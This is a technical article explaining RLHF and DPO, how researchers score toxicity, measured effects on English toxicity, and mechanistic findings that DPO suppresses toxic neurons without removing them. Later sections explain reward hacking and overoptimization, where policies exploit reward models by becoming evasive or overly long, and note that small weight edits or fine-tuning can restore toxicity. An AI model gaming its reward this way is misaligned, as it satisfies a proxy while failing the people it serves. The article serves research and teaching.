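# Limits of RLHF in reducing toxic output: reward hacking, distribution shift and languages other than English

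## What are RLHF, reward models and toxicity scores?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to make models more helpful and less likely to write insults, threats and hateful text, which researchers call "toxic".

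The toxicity comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of web text. Some of that text is abusive, and a model that predicts abuse well can also write it. RLHF is meant to reduce this, but it relies on a reward model, a learned substitute for human judgement. The reward model can give high scores to answers that people would dislike, and it can fail on text unlike the comparisons it was trained on. Most of those comparisons are in English, so both failures ought to be worse in other languages. Experiments have tested parts of this expectation, with mixed results, but many accounts treat it as established fact.

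### From demonstrations to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the RLHF recipe that later papers cite. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large text predictor, to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Imitation requires people who can write a good answer, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that it is often easier to get people to say which of two answers is better.

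In the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair, together with its prompt and a mark on the better answer, is one item of preference data. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and over 96% of their data was in English. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Each verdict of better or worse combined their judgements of whether an answer did what the user wanted, whether it was true and whether it was toxic.

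In the third stage a reward model learns to reproduce those verdicts. It takes a prompt and a response and gives out one number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the fine-tuned language model, by removing the last layer, which predicts tokens, and training the rest to output a score. The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It assumes that the chance of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The logistic function σ turns that difference into a probability between 0 and 1. For a prompt *x* the loss, which training drives down, is

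$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{better}}) - r(x, y_{\text{worse}})\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the answer people preferred two points above the other. It then gives their choice a probability of σ(2), or about 88%, and the loss is small, about 0.13. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

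The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the loss, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Rafailov and colleagues show formally that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The loss therefore doesn't put scores for different prompts on the same scale.

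The last stage trains the language model, from here on called the policy. It answers a fresh set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person judges the answers at this point. The policy trains to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

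The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The distance between the two models is measured by KL divergence, which is the average, over answers written by the policy π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the policy than under the reference model. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable as it was, then with β at 0.1 the penalty for that answer is about 0.3 points of reward, and the change is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than that.

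Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from producing only a few high-scoring answers. Ouyang and colleagues included it because optimization against a reward model can go too far. Developers can also collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers and use them to train a new reward model and then a new policy, although most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from the supervised models.

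A simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-*n* sampling, leaves the language model as it is. As *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the fine-tuned model writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference data. Rafailov and colleagues began with the objective above, whose ideal solution is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for the reward shows that any policy implies a reward equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term requires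 a sum over every possible answer, which takes a lot of computation to estimate, but it cancels because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The DPO loss is therefore the reward model's loss with these log-ratios, multiplied by β, in place of scores. Training on it raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with larger steps where the policy's implied ranking is wrong. DPO needs no sampling from the policy during training, and the reference model in the formula helps keep the policy from drifting too far, as the KL term does in RLHF. "Preference tuning" is the common name for RLHF and DPO together.

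### How researchers score toxicity

In most toxicity tests, a researcher gives a model the start of a sentence and an automatic scorer rates the model's continuation, because there is far too much text for people to read. The usual test set is *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built from English web pages. They took 100,000 sentences, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts are themselves toxic. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Before any training on human feedback, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation among the 25 for 87% of the toxic prompts and half of the harmless ones.

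The scorer was Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the conversation. The service scores text from 0 to 1, and studies of continuations commonly count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

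Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, report three metrics built on these scores:

- Expected maximum toxicity: the highest score among the *k* continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts. The usual *k* is 25.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the *k* continuations is toxic.
- Average toxicity: the mean score of all continuations.

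Suppose a prompt has five continuations that score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.80. Their maximum is 0.80, their average is 0.30, and the prompt counts as having a toxic continuation. A second prompt whose continuations all score 0.45 has a worse average but a lower maximum and no toxic continuation. A training method can therefore improve one metric and leave another almost unchanged.

The first two metrics also grow with *k*. If every continuation has an independent 3% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation among 25 is 53%. A model can therefore have a toxicity probability near one half even though most of its output is harmless. Li and colleagues found this pattern in mGPT, a small multilingual model, which had a toxicity probability of 46.8% but an average toxicity of only 0.121 before any detoxification.

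It is unclear whether a score of 0.8 can be read as a probability of 80%. Gehman and colleagues read scores as probabilities because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, argue that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which is unlike any real body of text. If so, a score might be a fair probability within that dataset but misleading elsewhere. Gehman and colleagues also compared the scorer with their own judgements, which agreed with it on 88% of 100 human-written documents and 80% of 100 samples of GPT-2's output. The samples were small, but they suggest that the scorer is somewhat less reliable on machine-written text, which is what the metrics are based on.

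Scores for the same text have also changed over time. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a later rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts in which about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, cutting the number of toxic prompts by about half. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark. Scores taken at one time can be compared within a study, but comparing them with scores from another year is risky.

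Perspective API covers 18 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. The same score may not mean the same level of toxicity in each language. *Toxic Bias*, a study of the German scores, found that German text scores significantly higher than text in other languages, even when the texts are translations of each other.

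As of October 2026, the service is due to end on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests after February 2026 and is not helping users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have archived scores for 5.9 million text snippets. The archive preserves a baseline for old datasets, but it cannot score a new model's output. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, covers seven languages.

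### Toxic continuations and harmful compliance

A toxic continuation is insulting, threatening or hateful text that a model writes when it continues a prompt. For example, given the words "The man at the next table turned round and told her", a model may continue with a slur and a threat. Harmful compliance is a different failure, in which a model carries out a harmful request that it should have refused, such as a request for help forging a prescription. If the model replies with clear and courteous steps, a toxicity scorer would probably give them a low score because they contain nothing rude. A refusal full of insults would get a high score.

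Training a model to avoid either toxic continuations or harmful compliance may not help with the other. A model can avoid a toxic continuation by writing something milder, but it has to recognise and decline a harmful request to avoid complying with it. RLHF produces that behaviour only if the comparisons favour it. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and told their contractors to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

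*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats safety failures and the eliciting of toxic text as two views of the same problem. Li and colleagues separate them for a strong reason, which is that results on cross-lingual transfer differ between the two. Cross-lingual transfer means that what a model learns in one language carries over to another without training in the second. Earlier studies had found little transfer when models learned to refuse malicious instructions, while Li and colleagues found a great deal of it for toxic continuations, so an average of the two kinds of result would misrepresent both.

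### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and many labelled datasets, while a low-resource language has little of either. The number of speakers doesn't reliably show which kind a language is. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two unnamed official national languages, one with about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, and the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles.

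Joshi and colleagues sorted the world's languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, their measure of raw text. Class 5, the richest, has seven languages, including English, Spanish, German, Japanese and French. Class 4 includes Russian, Korean and Vietnamese, which have nearly as much text but fewer labelled datasets. Indonesian and Hebrew are in class 3, with a strong web presence but little labelled data, and Zulu, Swahili and Amharic are in class 2. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and virtually no text for a model to train on.

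There is no agreed line between high-resource and low-resource languages. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) proposes five levels, from very low to very high, based on eleven dimensions, but researchers can set their own boundaries, so a language may count as low-resource in one study and mid-resource in another. The toxicity scorer also limits which languages a study can test. Perspective API covers 18 languages, none of which is among those that Joshi and colleagues name as examples of classes 0, 1 and 2. A result that depends on Perspective, even one for 17 languages, therefore covers better-resourced languages.

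Joshi and colleagues also did not count preference data, and a language can have plenty of text but hardly any preference comparisons. Wu and colleagues note that unlabelled text may be easy to find in many languages, whereas preference data costs more to gather and in principle requires human judgements in each language. In 2026, Dan and colleagues wrote that most preference data still came from a small set of high-resource languages.

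## How far does RLHF reduce toxic output in English?

The measured effect of RLHF on English toxicity ranges from no change to a drop from about a fifth of outputs being toxic to none. Much of the difference seems to come from what the preference comparisons rewarded and what the prompt asks the model to do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published the best-known results in 2022 and 2023, on models they have since replaced.

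### InstructGPT and the wording of the prompt

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They picked the prompts so that every level of toxicity was about equally common, which makes the scores higher than on the usual sample. Each prompt came in three versions: on its own, after an instruction to complete the sentence "in a polite, respectful, and unbiased manner", and after an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". Perspective API scored the completions. The mean scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), were:

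| Instruction | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With the respectful instruction, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, which is the figure people usually quote from this work. Its mean toxicity score, a different measure, was about 16% lower. Without an instruction, InstructGPT had no advantage, and with the offensive instruction its mean score was 40% higher than GPT-3's.

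The contractors also rated completions of 1,729 prompts, with and without the respectful instruction. Their ratings showed the same pattern, with InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when given the instruction and about the same without it. They did not rate completions produced under the offensive instruction, so the result for that instruction depends on the automatic scorer alone. The gap is large, though, and it also appears at 6 billion parameters, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 under the offensive instruction and GPT-3 scored 0.261. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, hardly differed from GPT-3 (0.263 against 0.250).

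The effect therefore depended on the prompt. Between the respectful and the offensive instruction, GPT-3's mean score changed by 0.05 and InstructGPT's by 0.20, so training had made the model about four times as responsive to whether the prompt asked for courtesy or abuse. This is roughly what we would expect from training on comparisons that put helpfulness first, because an abusive answer is, in a narrow sense, helpful to a user who asks for one. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that, in most cases, they follow an instruction even if the result could cause harm.

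The 25% also compares the whole training recipe with GPT-3, so it doesn't show how much the reward model contributed. With the respectful instruction, the supervised model's toxicity score was almost as low as InstructGPT's (0.199 against 0.196), and without an instruction it was lower. The contractors rated the supervised model the least toxic of the three, but they also liked its completions least and found that they followed the prompt least well. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it often wrote very short or degenerate text. A model can get a low toxicity score by writing very little, so the supervised model's lead may not mean much, but the reinforcement-learning stage may still have contributed little of the 25%.

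### Comparisons that reward harmlessness

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that InstructGPT had no training aimed specifically at harmlessness. In their own project at Anthropic, they collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into helping with something like a bank robbery or into using toxic language, and chose the *more* harmful response. The first batch of data held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

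A reward model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense for harmful requests, where the most helpful response is often the most harmful. It also shows that a reward model does not learn harmlessness just by learning what people find helpful. Reward models trained on a mixture of the two learned both.

Bai and colleagues compared the finished models by having crowdworkers chat with two at once, then converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A 100-point gap means that people prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke than models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The models trained for both were much less harmful and still very helpful, although harmlessness training can also make a model evasive.

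This is good evidence that the content of the comparisons matters, but weaker evidence about toxic continuations, because the crowdworkers counted both toxic language and compliance with harmful requests as harm, and a single rating can't separate the two. Bai and colleagues let the crowdworkers decide what counted as harmful, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The evaluations Bai and colleagues list include tests of bias, truthfulness and sentiment towards racial and religious groups, but no test of toxic continuations.

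Meta measured the toxicity of its Llama 2 models before and after chat training using ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic and benign statements about minority groups. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that 21.25% of the 7-billion-parameter base model's outputs were toxic, slightly fewer than the 23% for the first Llama model of that size. The larger Llama 2 base models were more toxic. Meta speculated that Llama 2 might have done no better than other models because the pretraining data was not aggressively filtered. Meta reported 0% for the chat models, and *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) started from that result to study their safeguards more closely.

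The drop from 21% to zero is the largest in this literature, but Meta measured it after all its safety measures, so it isn't the effect of RLHF alone. A score of zero also means that ToxiGen has become too easy to show what toxicity remains. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2024) used a harder set of 2,546 prompts, filtered from a million real conversations with chatbots for their tendency to bring out toxic behaviour. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had the lowest overall toxicity score of the models tested, which supports Meta's claim that its training worked. But that score was still 17.9, which shows that ToxiGen missed part of the problem.

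Two further studies compare the stages of training directly, but their results differ on how much the last stage, reinforcement learning, adds. *HRLAIF* (2024) used reinforcement learning with comparisons made by an AI model instead of people. On 6,500 ToxiGen prompts, the supervised model gave toxic responses 1.84% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the rate was 0.76% with the standard method and 0.61% with the paper's own variant. The relative reduction is large, but the absolute fall is from about 120 toxic responses to between 40 and 50.

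*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found no significant change in expected maximum toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts at any stage, only a slight rise after supervised fine-tuning and then a slight fall after PPO or DPO. The paper's explanation is that the responses people preferred were sometimes toxic. Supervised fine-tuning imitates the preferred responses, so it picks up their toxicity. PPO and DPO learn from the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and since the rejected one was usually more toxic, they reduce toxicity. If this is right, supervised fine-tuning reduced toxicity for InstructGPT because contractors had written its examples carefully, and it can raise toxicity when the examples are worse.

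### Measurements on later models

*DecodingTrust* (2023) provides the most direct comparison with GPT-3. It tested OpenAI's later GPT models on RealToxicityPrompts with 25 continuations per prompt. On harmless prompts, the expected maximum toxicity stayed below 0.13, and only about 1% of prompts led to any toxic continuation, compared with about 50% for GPT-3 in Gehman and colleagues' test. The two tests used different samples of prompts and different versions of the scorer, Perspective API, but the known drift in its scores is too small to explain a drop from 50% to 1%. The improvement is almost certainly real, but how much of it is due to RLHF is unknown because the later models also differ from GPT-3 in many other ways.

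*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) measured the average toxicity of models' responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Most models scored fairly low, and open models did about as well as proprietary ones. These scores suggest that the responses contained few insults or slurs, but they aren't evidence that the jailbreaks failed, because a response that politely complies with a harmful request also scores low.

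Toxic continuation remains a standard research task. In their 2026 survey, Dan and colleagues list it as one of three main tasks in work on toxicity, along with classifying toxic text and rewriting it in neutral language. They also write that alignment training reduces many overt harms. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used Perspective API to score the output of seven open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Outside researchers can run models of that size on their own machines, but these models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and their scores don't measure how toxic those systems' output is.

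### Key and value vectors

The tests above measure what models write. Other studies looked inside small models to find out what preference tuning changes there. Understanding their results requires some knowledge of a model's internal parts.

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 medium, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers, each of which adds to it. Within each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward layer then adds a contribution that depends only on the vector's current state. After the last layer, the model compares the result with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher probability of being the next token.

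Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 medium consists of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has two vectors of its own. The key vector *k* determines when the neuron responds, and the value vector *v* determines what it adds. For a current state *x*, the output of the layer is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The product of the key vector with *x* is large when the two point in a similar direction. The function *f* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. The result, *m*, is the neuron's activation. If the product for one neuron is 3, its activation is about 3, and the layer adds about three times its value vector to *x*. If the product is −1, the activation is about −0.16 and the neuron has little effect.

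Value vectors are fixed after training, so researchers can check which tokens each one makes more likely. Many do this for tokens that share a theme, and for some vectors that theme is abuse.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for these neurons in GPT-2 medium. They first trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on about 560,000 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe is a single direction in the model's internal state that separates toxic text from the rest with 94% accuracy. The researchers then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. The closest made the model more likely to produce swear words, or terms of contempt such as "idiots" and "losers".

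Toxic value vectors affect what GPT-2 writes. On 1,199 prompts chosen to bring out extremely toxic text, the model's mean Perspective score was 0.453. When Lee and colleagues subtracted just one of these vectors from its final state, the score fell to 0.305.

Next they trained the model with DPO on 24,576 pairs of continuations, without using human comparisons. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuations normally and the rejected ones while the probe steered it towards toxicity. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and lowered the score to 0.208, with little damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Given the words "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with an obscenity and the trained one with "work".

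The toxic value vectors were still there after training. Every set of weights in the trained model pointed in almost exactly the same direction as its original, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The toxic neurons could still promote swear words, but they activated less strongly. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in *x*, which moved it out of the region where the toxic key vectors respond.

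The tiny changes pointed in the opposite direction from the shift they produced. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the function *f*. Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and an inactive neuron has an activation slightly below zero. Multiplying a change by this small negative number reverses its direction, so thousands of small changes in one direction add up to a shift in the other.

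To check that the model could still produce toxic output, they made the key vectors of seven of the most toxic neurons ten times as long. The neurons then responded strongly again, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. The model's performance on ordinary text did not change.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) agree that DPO leaves the weights almost unchanged, but they dispute that lower activation of toxic neurons is the main reason the toxicity score falls. Lee is also an author of this study. It tests GPT-2 medium and three newer models, using the same 1,199 prompts and training pairs but scoring toxicity with Detoxify.

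Their main method is called activation patching. They took the untrained model, set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to the average values that those neurons have after DPO, and left everything else alone. If quieter toxic neurons were the whole explanation, the patched model should have been about as clean as the trained one. It wasn't:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
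|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

The rest of the reduction comes from small shifts across all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them contribute less to the toxic direction than before and the others contribute more, so the fall in toxicity is the net effect of many opposing changes. The neurons that reduce toxicity either have value vectors that point towards it and become less active, or have value vectors that point away from it and become more active. Each kind includes neurons with positive and with slightly negative activations, which makes four groups. When Yang and colleagues patched all four groups, toxicity fell below the level that DPO had reached in GPT-2 and Mistral, and came close to it in the other two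 models.

They also reproduced the effect without training. Changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that should reduce toxicity, lowered the scores at least as much as DPO in all four models. The edited models reproduced the wording of Wikipedia text slightly less well.

This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' finding that editing only seven neurons restores toxicity. Making a key vector ten times as long can cause a neuron to activate more strongly than it ever did in the original model. That is enough to produce toxic text again, but it doesn't show that the same neurons accounted for the earlier improvement. The patching experiment tests that directly, so it is the better guide to what DPO does.

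The four groups depend on treating toxicity as one direction inside the model, which is a weakness. When Yang and colleagues tried several directions at once in GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one direction and as the reverse along another, and the grouping no longer held. The measured shares in the table are less affected by this problem than the account of the groups, since they come from toxicity scores on actual output.

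### Suppressed but not removed

Both studies support the view that DPO suppresses a model's ability to write toxic text without removing it. This matters most for models whose weights are public, because anyone who can edit the weights can bring the toxicity back with very little effort. Lee and colleagues cite other work in which as few as 100 training examples undid a model's safety training. Yang and colleagues suggest that even a small disturbance anywhere in the model might be enough, because the protective changes are spread so thinly. They inferred this from the pattern of changes and did not test it by attacking a trained model.

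It is less clear whether the same mechanism applies when a user can only type prompts. A prompt also changes *x*, so some prompts may push it back to where the toxic neurons activate. Lee and colleagues suggest this is why jailbreaks work, but their own demonstration edited the weights and used no jailbreak prompt. InstructGPT's behaviour under the offensive instruction fits this explanation, since it could plainly still write abuse after training. But InstructGPT was several hundred times larger than GPT-2 medium, and it was trained with PPO on human rankings, not with DPO on machine-generated pairs. Yang and colleagues expect RLHF to work through similar small shifts but leave the question to later research.

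Suppression can still be effective. In these experiments, DPO cut toxicity by half or more on prompts selected to provoke the worst output, and most users never send such prompts. Complete removal would also have drawbacks. Meta left its pretraining data largely unfiltered partly because a base model trained on hateful text can be better at tasks such as detecting hate speech.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are shallow because of the KL penalty, which may favour many tiny adjustments over a few large ones. They mention a contrasting study in which ordinary fine-tuning, without a KL penalty, mostly changed the late layers. If they are right, a weaker penalty might let RLHF alter the toxic neurons themselves, but the policy could also drift further from the original model.

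## How does training against a reward model go wrong?

A policy that drifts far from its starting model may produce answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. RLHF makes those answers more probable because it trains only on the score. The score then rises while the quality people wanted stays the same or gets worse, which is called reward hacking. When the aim is less toxicity, a policy can hack the reward by refusing to answer or by avoiding any mention of groups that people often insult.

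### What counts as reward hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward, which measures what people want, with a proxy reward, which stands in for it during training. Let *J* be the average reward that a policy earns. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

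$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a choice of rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is never worth less in truth. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although cleaning those two is worth twice as much.

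Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that only cleans the attic, one day in ten, earns an average of 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy wrongly ranks the first robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary their probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is the relevant result for RLHF because a language model chooses its words by probability. When there are only finitely many policies to choose from, other unhackable proxies exist under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original theorem.

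This definition is very strict. A reward model counts as hackable if some change to the policy could raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, whether or not training is likely to make that change. Almost every reward model is hackable in this sense, including useful ones. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a hackable proxy might be safe under limited optimization.

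Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the model before RLHF. Hacking then occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, a model that becomes somewhat evasive but much less abusive may still count as an improvement, although Skalse and colleagues' definition would class its reward as hackable.

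### Why random error is not enough

A reward model can make many mistakes without causing true quality to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show this with a simple model in which each score is the true reward plus independent random noise. Suppose the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better, because half of the variation in scores is noise. Picking higher-scoring answers therefore still raises the true reward on average, but by half as much as it raises the score.

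The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors follow a pattern that training can exploit. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Training then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any in the comparisons, where extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Errors of this kind appear on text unlike the preference data, and such text is a problem even when no one is training against the reward model.

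### A gold reward model in place of people

Researchers need to measure true quality many times during training to find the point where it starts to fall, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

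They measured how far the policy had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-*n* sampling there is an exact formula for the divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a *d* of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 to about 3.2.

As optimization went on, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The gain in gold score over the initial policy followed a different formula for each method:

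$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, α determines the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how strongly further optimization reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results up to *n* = 1,000. The formula then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000, which is a much stronger test than fitting a curve to results already collected.

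Here is an invented case for best-of-*n* sampling, with α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Distance *d* | Number of answers *n* (approximate) | Gain without the β term | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at 1 when *d* = 2. At *d* = 3 the developer generates thousands of times as many answers as at *d* = 1 for the same benefit, and at *d* = 4 the chosen answer is no better on average than one picked at random. In general, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance.

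For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. But the distances for the two methods are not comparable. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy for the same improvement, because each step starts from the result of the last. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

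Larger reward models were harder to exploit, since β fell steadily as they grew. Halving β in the invented case would double the peak gain to 2 and move the peak to *d* = 4. A larger policy did not overoptimize more, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also described DPO and similar methods well. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

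### How much optimization the data can support

More preference data also helps, but the returns diminish quickly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times gave no improvement.

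Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The idea is that optimization amounts to picking the best answer from a set of random draws. If true quality follows a bell curve, the best of *M* draws improves only as the square root of log *M*, and comparisons can't identify a better answer than the best one they cover.

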